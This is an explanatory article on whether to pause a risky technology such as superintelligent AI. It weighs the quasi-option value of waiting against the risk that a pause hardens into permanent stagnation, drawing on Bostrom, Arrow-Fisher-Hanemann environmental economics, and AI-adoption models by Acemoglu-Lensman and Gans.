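# Pausing a Risky Technology: Option Value and the Danger of Lasting Stagnation

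## What is the disagreement about pausing and irreversibility?

A moratorium on a technology is a decision to stop developing or using it, usually for fear of what it may do. Some moratoria last a few months and others have no end date. People disagree about how much would be lost by a halt if the danger turns out to be manageable, and about whether anyone will be able to lift the halt later. Most of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The same questions arise for any technology that could do lasting harm to the whole world.

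The usual case for a pause rests on an asymmetry between launching and waiting:

1. If the launch of a dangerous technology goes badly enough, nobody can undo it.
2. People who pause can lift the pause later.
3. While the pause lasts, they may learn how dangerous the technology is, or how to make it safer.
4. So they should pause, because a pause keeps both options open and a launch keeps only one.

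Economists call the benefit of waiting described in the third premise quasi-option value. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends a cautious form of the argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that safety work takes time, and that developers who run out of time at any stage may build systems they cannot control. He therefore supports what he calls building the brakes, which means giving societies the means to slow or stop AI development in case the evidence shows that they must.

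Critics of pausing can agree that a disastrous launch is final. What they doubt is the second premise:

1. A halt that its authors mean to be temporary may harden into one that never ends.
2. If it never ends, humanity may remain for good far below the level of technology it could have reached.
3. That outcome closes off most of humanity's possible future, as extinction would.
4. So a pause carries an irreversible risk of its own, and anyone choosing between a pause and a launch has to compare two such risks.

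The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary of this debate. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In the last, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is. He doesn't oppose every pause, and in many of his models the best policy includes a short one late in development, when researchers can test the finished system before releasing it widely.

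The critics show that a pause carries an irreversible risk, but not how serious that risk is. Suppose a pause had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanent and cut the chance of a disastrous launch by five percentage points. It would still look worthwhile despite the irreversible risk.

Its second premise also needs support, because a halt normally covers only one technology. A permanent ban on one type of weapon would hardly hold civilization back, but a permanent halt on AI might. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it. A lasting halt on a more general technology comes closer to halting progress as a whole.

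### Existential catastrophe and permanent stagnation

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorts such catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, which means having economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It only has to be able to do these things quickly and easily, not actually do them. A society may therefore be mature even if it chooses not to build a dangerous machine it knows how to build, but it may not be mature if it stopped before learning how.

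| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace human beings |
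| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A hostile alien civilization destroys it |

Permanent stagnation takes three forms. In unrecovered collapse, civilization loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers until humanity dies out. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above where it stands now but far below technological maturity. Plateauing matters most to the question of pausing because a halt on technology could cause it while leaving cities, laws and universities intact.

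Bostrom's example of a plateau is the regime in the table, which he says ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain might make impossible to overthrow. In 2013 he thought rapid social and technological change made the threat look less imminent. He also expected a plateau to become less stable the longer it had to last, since something would eventually push civilization up towards maturity or down towards collapse. But he also thought that a protective system able to watch the entire world population, or to censor hazardous information indefinitely, would bring its own risk of permanent stagnation. Enforcing a strict global halt could require such a system.

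The first two classes in the table are descriptive, because whether humanity dies out or never reaches maturity is a matter of fact, while calling a mature civilization flawed or ruined requires a value judgement. A person can therefore accept that a permanent halt would count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme and still deny that it would be very bad. Bostrom allows for this, since he says existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. Someone who would be content with a peaceful, moderately advanced society lasting millions of years disagrees with him about the value of maturity, and the classification cannot settle that disagreement.

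Bostrom derives maxipok from the same scheme. It is a rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Because the scheme counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, as it does extinction, a permanent halt is a failure under maxipok, and the rule does not automatically favour caution.

### Three kinds of halt

People who argue about pauses often have different policies in mind. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. At least three different proposals are called a pause.

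One kind of pause is a short halt. Bostrom imagines that American and Chinese AI projects are about equally advanced and agree to suspend large training runs (the computations that produce new models) for a fixed period, while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. A single company could also stop on its own and use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but only until a competitor catches up.

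Another is a halt until some condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until governments have adequate safeguards in place, which might take decades. How long such a halt lasts depends on how demanding the condition is and who decides whether it has been met. A condition that can never be met would make the halt permanent, even if that was not the intention. Some advocates would ask for something like a formal proof of safety, and Carlsmith objects that such absolute standards ignore the risks that accumulate during the delay.

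The last is an indefinite ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website hosts a model agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would forbid superintelligence and has no expiry date. Even this need not be relinquishment, the decision to give up a technology. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

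These halts differ in what happens if nobody acts. A halt with a fixed end date lapses unless somebody renews it. A conditional halt continues until somebody with authority declares the condition met, and an indefinite ban continues until somebody repeals it.

Bostrom thinks the risk of permanent abandonment also depends on who imposes the pause. He considers the risk lowest when a company pauses by using up its lead over competitors. He thinks it is higher under a government moratorium, especially one brought about by a popular movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence, and highest under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, since development could not continue anywhere.

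Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause followed by a return to the old race. He would prefer standing rules that apply at each new level of capability, with a workable procedure for approving the next step as well as forbidding it.

### Duration and irreversibility

A choice is irreversible to the degree that undoing it is difficult or impossible. How long its effects last is a separate matter. For example, a ban may last a century even though the legislature could repeal it at any time, and a launch that takes an afternoon may be impossible to undo.

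In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom wrote that humanity might endure worldwide eras of cultural or religious repression, "provided they are transitory." He wrote that humanity could also recover from a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, though it would be horrible, and final for many of its victims. By the same test, a very long halt in technological progress that could still end is lasting stagnation, which becomes permanent only if humanity never reaches maturity.

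The draft treaty shows how the two measures can differ. Its duration is unlimited, but its annotations point out that treaties of this kind do end. The United States and the Soviet Union set no time limit on their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A state could leave the proposed AI treaty with twelve months' notice. But it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it would face sabotage or military attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Every party would have to accept any change to the main text.

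The drafters made exit hard because one country's departure could set off a race. But in any serious halt, the penalties that stop a reckless government from breaking it also make it hard for a careful government to leave when it has good reason to think the danger has passed.

Being able to reverse a pause may also matter little if humanity does not survive to do so. Other hazards continue during a pause, and if humanity goes extinct before repealing a ban, the result is the same as if the ban could never have been repealed. Bostrom compares humanity's situation to a rocket in flight, which cannot avoid a crash by burning just enough fuel to hover. The brightening sun also sets a deadline, since it will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

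Launches also vary in how reversible they are. Bostrom (2026) models the launch of superintelligence as a single event, but says the real process may be a gradual series of advances and deployments. Developers might be able to reverse some of the early steps. A successful launch could be as hard to undo as a disastrous one, though nobody would want to undo it.

### Two views of whose future counts

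The importance of the difference between a long halt and a permanent one depends on whose well-being counts. On the total view, everyone's well-being counts, including that of people not yet born, and an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses a simple version: most lives have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. On a person-affecting view, choices matter because of how they affect people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a narrower form that counts only people now alive.

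On the total view, the most important question is whether the halt ends. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10<sup>18</sup> years of life in total. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10<sup>34</sup> years. A century's delay is therefore trivial if humanity still spreads that far, but a permanent halt would lose almost all of the possible value, even if life during the halt is pleasant.

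Delay is itself irreversible for people who die before a technology that might have saved them arrives. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. In 2002 he argued that if we judge the future by what it offers people alive today, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilization eighty years from now could count as an existential disaster, because nearly everyone alive today would have died first. He left open whether we should judge it that way. If we do, repealing a ban after eighty years would come too late for almost everyone who counts, and a permanent ban would be scarcely worse for them.

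## Why can waiting be valuable when one choice cannot be undone?

The usual case for a pause depends on what people may learn while they wait. Economists worked out the value of such learning in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wild land. Building would destroy the land for good, and nobody knew how valuable it would be if it stayed wild. Analysts usually handled this uncertainty by averaging the possible values and treating the average as certain. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that this shortcut leads people to make irreversible choices too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

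### The two-period model

Suppose a government owns a tract of wild land and can develop it now, develop it later or leave it wild. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the problem with three main assumptions:

- Development is permanent, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second.
- The government knows what development would bring in the first period but not what it would bring in the second.
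- Each hectare is worth as much as the last, so the best choice is always to develop the whole tract or none of it.

They also assume that developing the land doesn't affect what the government learns between the two periods. That is reasonable if the main unknown is, say, whether a plant growing there has medical uses, because biologists can study the plant without developing the land. It is less reasonable for a technology whose dangers only show up when it is used.

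Let B<sub>1</sub> be the benefit in the first period and B<sub>2</sub> the benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land. θ is what the government doesn't yet know, E is the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ, and max is the larger of two numbers.

| What the government does now | Total value over both periods |
|---|---|
| Develops | B<sub>1</sub>(1) + E[B<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)] |
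| Holds back and learns nothing | B<sub>1</sub>(0) + max{E[B<sub>2</sub>(0, θ)], E[B<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)]} |
| Holds back and learns θ | B<sub>1</sub>(0) + E[max{B<sub>2</sub>(0, θ), B<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)}] |

The last two rows differ only in the order of E and max. A government that learns nothing has to pick one use for the land and accept the average result of that use. If it learns θ first, it can pick the better use for each value of θ. Learning can't make it worse off on average, since it could ignore what it learned and choose as it would have anyway. Learning adds nothing to the value in the first row, because the land stays developed whatever the government finds out.

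Quasi-option value is the value of holding back with learning minus the value of holding back without it (the third row minus the second). Hanemann (1989) analysed this definition in *Information and the concept of option value*. Quasi-option value is a value of information only for someone who has held back, and it is never negative.

### Why ignoring future learning favours development

A government that works with averages values holding back as if it would learn nothing in the meantime. If it will in fact learn something, it undervalues holding back, though it still values development correctly. This can lead it to develop land that it should have left alone for the time being, but never to leave land alone that it should have developed at once.

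The value of waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 10 on average, and every entry in the table is such an average. That person would still hold back in some cases where the averages favour development, because better-informed choices have better results on average.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as an imaginary tax on development. If the government subtracts quasi-option value from the value of developing now, it can use averages for everything else and still make the right choice. The tax discourages development but doesn't forbid it. Arrow and Fisher said in their original paper that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, and that irreversibility just reduces the benefits that people weigh against the costs.

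To show how large the correction might be, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) used a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in a remote mountain range in Mexico that doesn't need replanting every year. A successful hybrid could make corn cheaper to grow, but clearing the land first would have destroyed the plant. Fisher and Hanemann considered the choice between preserving and developing the land as it stood before the discovery. They gave preservation a 25 per cent chance of bringing any future benefit, and development a 90 per cent chance.

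The future benefits of development averaged $3.111 billion, and those of preservation averaged $0.763 billion. But in some cases preservation would turn out to be worth more, and a government that had waited could then preserve the land. Quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so immediate development made sense only if its extra benefit in the first period exceeded that amount. An analyst using only the averages would have developed the land immediately for any extra first-period benefit, however small.

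### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a risky technology, with launching in place of developing. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the technology is safe and launching it is worth 100, and a 0.3 probability that it is dangerous and launching it is worth −200. Never launching it is worth 0. Waiting for one period reduces the total value by 5, whatever happens afterwards.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
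|---|---|---|
| Never launch | | 0 |
| Launch now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 10 − 5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, launch only if safe | 0.7 × 100 − 5 | 65 |
| Wait, run a test that catches half the dangerous cases, launch if it finds nothing | 0.7 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 − 5 | 35 |

With full learning, quasi-option value is 65 − 5, or 60. This equals 0.3 × 200, the chance that a launch would be a mistake multiplied by the damage it would do. For all-or-nothing choices, Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, explains this value as the average loss from cases in which people would reverse the decision if they could. The multiplication shortcut works here because launching looks better than never launching on present information.

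Most tests are imperfect. The one in the last row never raises a false alarm but misses half the dangerous cases. After a clean result, the technology still has about an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to justify a launch. With this test, waiting is worth 35 and quasi-option value falls to 30. If a test without false alarms catches a share *c* of the dangerous cases, quasi-option value is 60 × *c* and waiting is worth 5 more than that. Waiting beats an immediate launch, which is worth 10, as long as the test catches more than one dangerous case in twelve. A test that caught one in twenty would still have a positive quasi-option value of 3, but waiting for it would be worth only 8, so an immediate launch would be better.

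False alarms reduce the value of a test because they stop safe launches. If the test in the table also flagged a tenth of safe technologies, waiting would be worth 28. If it flagged 45 per cent of them, people would gain nothing by waiting for the result. An alarm would be such weak evidence that launching would still have a slightly positive expected value, so people would launch whatever the result was.

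Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) proves a more general version of this point for natural resource use. The prospect of better information should make people more cautious only if some possible news would lead them to go ahead and other news would lead them to hold back.

### Other meanings of "option value"

Economists also use "option value" for two other quantities. Burton Weisbrod introduced the older one in 1964, and it comes from aversion to risk. Suppose someone may or may not want to visit a forest one day. Her option price is the most she would pay now to make sure the forest will still be there. Option value in this older sense is that price minus the benefit she can expect on average. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that calculating it requires knowing her attitude to risk.

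Fisher (1997) notes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that economists now agree the older option value can be positive or negative. The older concept also involves no learning over time. A person could therefore reject every risk-aversion argument for a pause and still have to account for quasi-option value.

The other quantity comes from the study of business investment. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A firm that invests gives up the chance to wait for more information, and they count that loss as part of the cost of investing. They define the value of being able to delay as the value of the firm's best choice when it can invest now or later, minus the value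 of its best choice when it must invest now or never.

In the technology example, waiting to learn before deciding is worth 65, and launching today, the best now-or-never choice, is worth 10. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference between them, 55. Quasi-option value is 60 because it compares informed waiting with launching later without learning anything, which is worth only 5 because of the delay.

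The gap can be much wider. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework (2015)* works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period for ever. A widget sells for 200 now. In the next period the price will change to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10 per cent per period, the firm's choices have these values:

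- Building now is worth 600.
- Committing now to build in the next period is worth 545.
- Waiting, and building only if the price rises, is worth 773.

The Dixit–Pindyck value is 173 and quasi-option value is about 227.

Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are equal only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point. In *What's the Option?* (2013), Traeger worked out the exact relation between them and the decision rule for each.

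A positive Dixit–Pindyck value always means that waiting is better, but the chooser must still weigh a positive quasi-option value against the losses from delay. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and will bring in either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Doing it now is worth 1 on average. If delay shrinks all later costs and benefits by 40 per cent, waiting to learn the outcome before deciding is worth only 0.9 on average, so it is better to go ahead at once even though quasi-option value is 0.3. Showing that people would learn something valuable during a pause is therefore not enough to show that they should pause.

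### When learning makes waiting worthwhile

According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value arises from uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to learn by waiting. People must also be willing to act on what they learn. The model takes this for granted by assuming that whoever decides in the second period picks the better option.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the uncertainty is large enough. If the chance of danger in the example were 1 per cent instead of 30, launching now would be worth 97 and waiting for the truth only 94. If it were 96 per cent, giving up at once would be worth 0 and waiting −1. Learning is worth most when launching and giving up have about the same expected value, which in this example happens when the chance of danger is one in three. People who disagree about how dangerous a technology is will therefore often disagree about the value of waiting, even if they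 accept the same model.

Irreversibility matters because people cannot launch first and correct the mistake later. If they could withdraw a dangerous technology before it did any harm, launching now would be worth 70, which is more than waiting. Many choices are partly reversible. The OECD chapter notes that a forest may grow back on farmland, though with a different ecology. If people could withdraw the technology after it had done a tenth of the damage, launching now would be worth 64 and waiting 65, so the two options would be nearly equal. The model also treats holding back as fully reversible, which critics of pausing deny.

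Waiting is valuable only if people learn something before the next decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call it unrealistic to assume that information simply arrives with time, since somebody usually has to spend money and effort to get it. If nobody does research during a pause, and no relevant news arrives from elsewhere, people bear the losses from delay and gain nothing. Learning can also take too long to make waiting worthwhile. If people needed twelve periods to find out whether the technology was safe, and lost 5 in each, waiting would be worth 10, the same as launching immediately. Waiting may also be unable to answer some questions, in which case, according to the OECD chapter, people gain nothing by delay.

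Waiting for research has quasi-option value only if the decision-maker would act on either result. A company that would launch even if the research showed the technology to be dangerous gets 5 from waiting, less than from launching now. A government that would keep its ban even if the research showed the technology to be safe gets −5. In both cases the quasi-option value disappears, although the research is just as good. Only a decision-maker who would launch a safe technology and give up a dangerous one gets 65.

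### When a launch can be partial

So far the choice has been all or nothing, but a government can develop half a valley, and a company can release a technology in stages. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when any level of development between none and full is possible.

In the all-or-nothing model, the value of learning equals the imaginary tax on development because there is only one unit to decide about. Graham-Tomasi showed in 1985 that the two differ in a model where each extra hectare of development brings less benefit than the one before. The value of learning is the total gain from having the information, while the tax applies to each extra hectare and measures how far people should cut back because the information is coming.

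In his model, the prospect of learning still led to less development in the first period, provided there was a real chance of discovering that people had developed too much. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) also concludes that a government that can divide the land should preserve a larger share if it expects to learn more.

That result does not hold for every problem. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition that determines the direction in many cases. Suppose people launch a little more of a technology now. This changes the benefits they can get later, by an amount that depends on what they will by then believe about the danger. The condition concerns the shape of that relationship:

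1. Better information spreads out the beliefs that people may end up with. They are more likely to become nearly sure that the technology is safe, or nearly sure that it is dangerous.
2. If a graph of the change in later benefits against beliefs is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, spreading out the beliefs lowers the average change. People should then launch no more now than they would with poorer information, and often less.
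3. If the graph is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, spreading out the beliefs raises the average change, and people should launch at least as much now.

The technology example meets the condition for caution. Suppose people can launch any fraction of the technology, with benefits and harms in proportion. If they later put the chance of danger below one in three, they will launch all of it anyway, so launching a little more now makes no difference to their later benefits. If they put it above one in three, they will wish they had launched nothing, and the extra amount does more expected harm the higher the chance of danger. A graph of the extra amount's effect against the chance of danger is therefore flat up to one in three and then slopes down, so it is concave.

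Epstein also studied a firm that buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows more about the price of its product. The prospect of learning leads the firm to buy fewer machines if it can easily use workers in their place, and more if it can't. Epstein used his condition to argue that the prospect of learning is not reliably a reason for restraint when later benefits depend directly on the earlier choice, as they do for this firm.

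Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have read too much into such cases. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning may still favour caution where the condition fails. They show the same of two later conditions that other economists had presented as necessary. They define caution differently, as staying close to the position that leaves the most choices open later. A firm that can't easily replace machines with workers, for example, may keep more choices open by buying some machines than by buying none. They found two kinds of case in which the effect does fail, but consider them special and probably of little practical importance.

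According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. Information is still worth having in that case, but expecting it may no longer be a reason to do less now.

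## When does the case for waiting weaken or reverse?

The two-period model assumes that people can always end a halt, that they learn simply by waiting, and that a single decision-maker controls the technology. If any of these assumptions fails, the case for waiting weakens and sometimes reverses.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Climate economists ran into the first problem in the 1990s. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so governments can't easily make up later for doing too little about emissions. But if they do too much, they can't recover the money spent on equipment that has no other use. People who want to postpone climate policy sometimes argue that the science is advancing quickly and that waiting avoids spending money on the wrong measures. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value points out that warming continues in the meantime, so both acting and waiting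 cause irreversible losses.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied how expecting to learn more affects decisions about pollutants that build up over time. People may want to emit less today in case the damage turns out to be serious and permanent, but they may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be useless.

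An earlier paper had shown how to combine the two effects. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered a lake that may never recover if pollution continues past some unknown point. Even after the water clears, for example, the trout may not come back if another species has taken their place. Here the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. The government can build a treatment plant now or leave the lake alone, and the prospect of learning changes the comparison by this amount:

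Value of later information if the government builds − value of later information if it doesn't

The prospect of learning strengthens the case for building now if information would be worth more after building than after doing nothing, and weakens it if information would be worth less. With wild land, learning could only favour holding back. But if the government can't recover the cost of the plant, information loses some of its value whether the government builds or does nothing, so learning can favour either choice.

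In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of learning was a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions less at first. Many economists had assumed the opposite. They also showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his method can't be used to determine whether learning favours more caution or less.

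Past emissions limit people's later choices only if the news is so bad that they want to remove gas from the air faster than they can. If they would still want to emit something after any likely news, they can make up for earlier emissions by emitting less.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, modeled when a government should adopt a policy if adoption has costs that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait, and environmental damage is also irreversible, which is a reason to adopt early. Saphores and Carr found that people should curb emissions immediately if uncertainty about the environment is large enough, but that when it is small, the two irreversibilities favor opposite choices and there is no simple rule. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe the best policy using an environmental threshold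 and an economic one.

It can also be unclear whether better information favors waiting when people can pay to repair damage. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, considered a resource that people can restore for a fixed cost per unit. This cost limits how much they can lose from bad news, so better information may lead them to develop either more or less at first. Mäler suggests that this may be why serious scholars have reached such different conclusions about global warming.

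Writing about precaution in general, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly accepted in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators should sometimes give something up to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm. But he argued that they must look for irreversible losses on every side, because precautions can cause them too. A rule against every action that might do irreversible harm could therefore forbid the precaution as well as the dangerous activity. With a pause, the main irreversible loss would come from its hardening into lasting stagnation.

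### A pause that may harden

Mäler also considered development that might turn out to be irreversible, and found that people should develop less the more likely this is. By the same reasoning, the case for a pause weakens the more likely the pause is to become permanent.

In the technology example, launching has a 30 per cent chance of being worth −200, and waiting lowers the payoff by 5. We can add a probability *q* that a pause becomes permanent and nobody ever launches the technology. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of these studies.

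Let *G* be the average value of choosing after the pause, before subtracting the cost of delay. It is 70 if people learn the truth, and 40 if they only have a test that catches half the dangerous cases. Let *S* be the value of permanent stagnation. Then:

Value of pausing = (1 − *q*) × *G* + *q* × *S* − 5

Launching now is worth 10, so pausing is better when:

(1 − *q*) × *G* + *q* × *S* − 5 > 10

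*q* < (*G* − 15) / (*G* − *S*)

The table shows how likely hardening would have to be before launching became the better choice.

| What people learn during the pause | If stagnation is worth 0 | If stagnation is worth −200 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 55/70, or about 79% | 55/270, or about 20% |
| The result of the half-accurate test | 25/40, or about 63% | 25/240, or about 10% |

The percentages in the middle column are high because a hardened pause there is no worse than never launching. People lose the benefits if the technology is safe but avoid the harm if it is dangerous. In the last column, a hardened pause is as bad as a disastrous launch, so even a modest chance of hardening can outweigh the value of everything people might learn.

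In this example, the value of stagnation affects the answer more than the accuracy of the test does. The OECD chapter reports a similar result for tropical forests in Costa Rica. A 2002 study found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

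The formula assumes that a pause is equally likely to harden whether the technology is safe or dangerous. A pause would do more harm if it hardened only when the technology was safe, perhaps because regulators refused to accept good evidence. With full learning and stagnation worth 0, the highest acceptable chance of hardening would then fall from 79 to 55 per cent. Past moratoria give some indication of how large *q* might be.

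The last column also assumes that people who give up the technology after discovering it is dangerous end with 0, while people whose pause hardens end with −200. This difference makes sense if the first group would give up only one dangerous design, while a hardened pause would also block safer designs or other technologies. It makes less sense if civilization can't reach maturity without this particular technology.

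Suppose that giving up the technology for any reason means permanent stagnation, worth −200. Then people who learn that it is dangerous gain nothing by refusing to launch it, since they get −200 either way. Waiting to find out whether it is dangerous is worth only 5, even if the pause is certain to end, so launching at once is better. A pause could still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of danger from 30 per cent to below about 28 per cent, because the added safety would outweigh the loss from the delay. People who think the technology is indispensable should therefore judge a pause by how much safer it makes the launch.

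### Learning by using the technology

In Fisher and Hanemann's models, people learn the same amount whatever they choose. Two recent models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they differ on whether people's choices affect how much they learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a case for slow adoption. Their main assumptions are:

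- A new technology can replace an old one in every sector of the economy, and it improves faster than the old one.
- The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random date.
- After a disaster, the technology does damage in every sector that uses it. The more capable it is, the greater the damage, and some sectors can't switch back.
- The date of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology.

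On these assumptions, each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none is coming, even if nobody has adopted the technology yet. A sector should adopt it once the extra output today is greater than the loss the sector risks by being unable to switch back. Sectors where the potential damage is small should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

The main illustration assumes a 20 per cent initial chance of a disaster, with an average arrival time of 20 years if it is coming. A sector that has adopted the technology has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output. If no disaster occurs, the model's rule for updating beliefs lowers the chance of one to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40.

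If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the best path takes almost 60. The slower pace is better partly because faster improvement also makes a disaster more damaging, and partly because a short delay loses relatively little when so much of the benefit lies in the future. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

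In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can find out about harms without using the technology, which he calls "lab learning". In his alternative, learning by doing, they have to use it. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of his model's two periods equals the share of the economy that uses it, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it.

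Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1, that a harmful technology does damage of 3, and that the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Let μ be the chance that the technology is harmful. Without learning, people should adopt it only if μ is below one in three. If they can learn by doing and can reverse adoption, they can adopt it fully, discover the truth and keep it only if it is harmless. This is worthwhile when:

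1 − 3μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) > 0

μ < 1.9/3.9, or about 49 per cent

If μ were 40 per cent, people would expect to lose in the first period but should adopt the technology anyway, because of what they would learn.

If people can't reverse adoption, they still learn from using the technology, but using it also commits them to part of any harm. With the same numbers and μ at 30 per cent, they should start with about 59 per cent of the economy. If they couldn't learn, they would adopt everywhere at once. With μ at 35 per cent, they should start with about 46 per cent, whereas without learning they would not adopt at all.

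In Gans's results for the first period, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology based on current information, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists may adopt more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists don't change |

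The type of harm determines which version of learning is more realistic. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real-world use.

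Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that early use might help people learn, and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for later research. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans favours small experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. Their positions therefore differ less in practice than in their models.

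Neither model includes a disaster that nobody survives. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy continues after the disaster. In Gans's model, people always reach the second period and can use what they have learned. Gans says he is mainly concerned with harms that have recent precedents, such as automation, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

In the technology example, suppose that people learn nothing by waiting, but that a trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal one period later whether the technology is dangerous. If a dangerous technology does only a tenth of its damage during the trial, the trial is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 − 5, or 59, compared with 10 for an immediate launch. But if even a small trial could cause the full disaster, the trial is worth only 5. Learning by doing is therefore a good argument for early use when harm grows with the scale of use, but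 not when a single use could be fatal.

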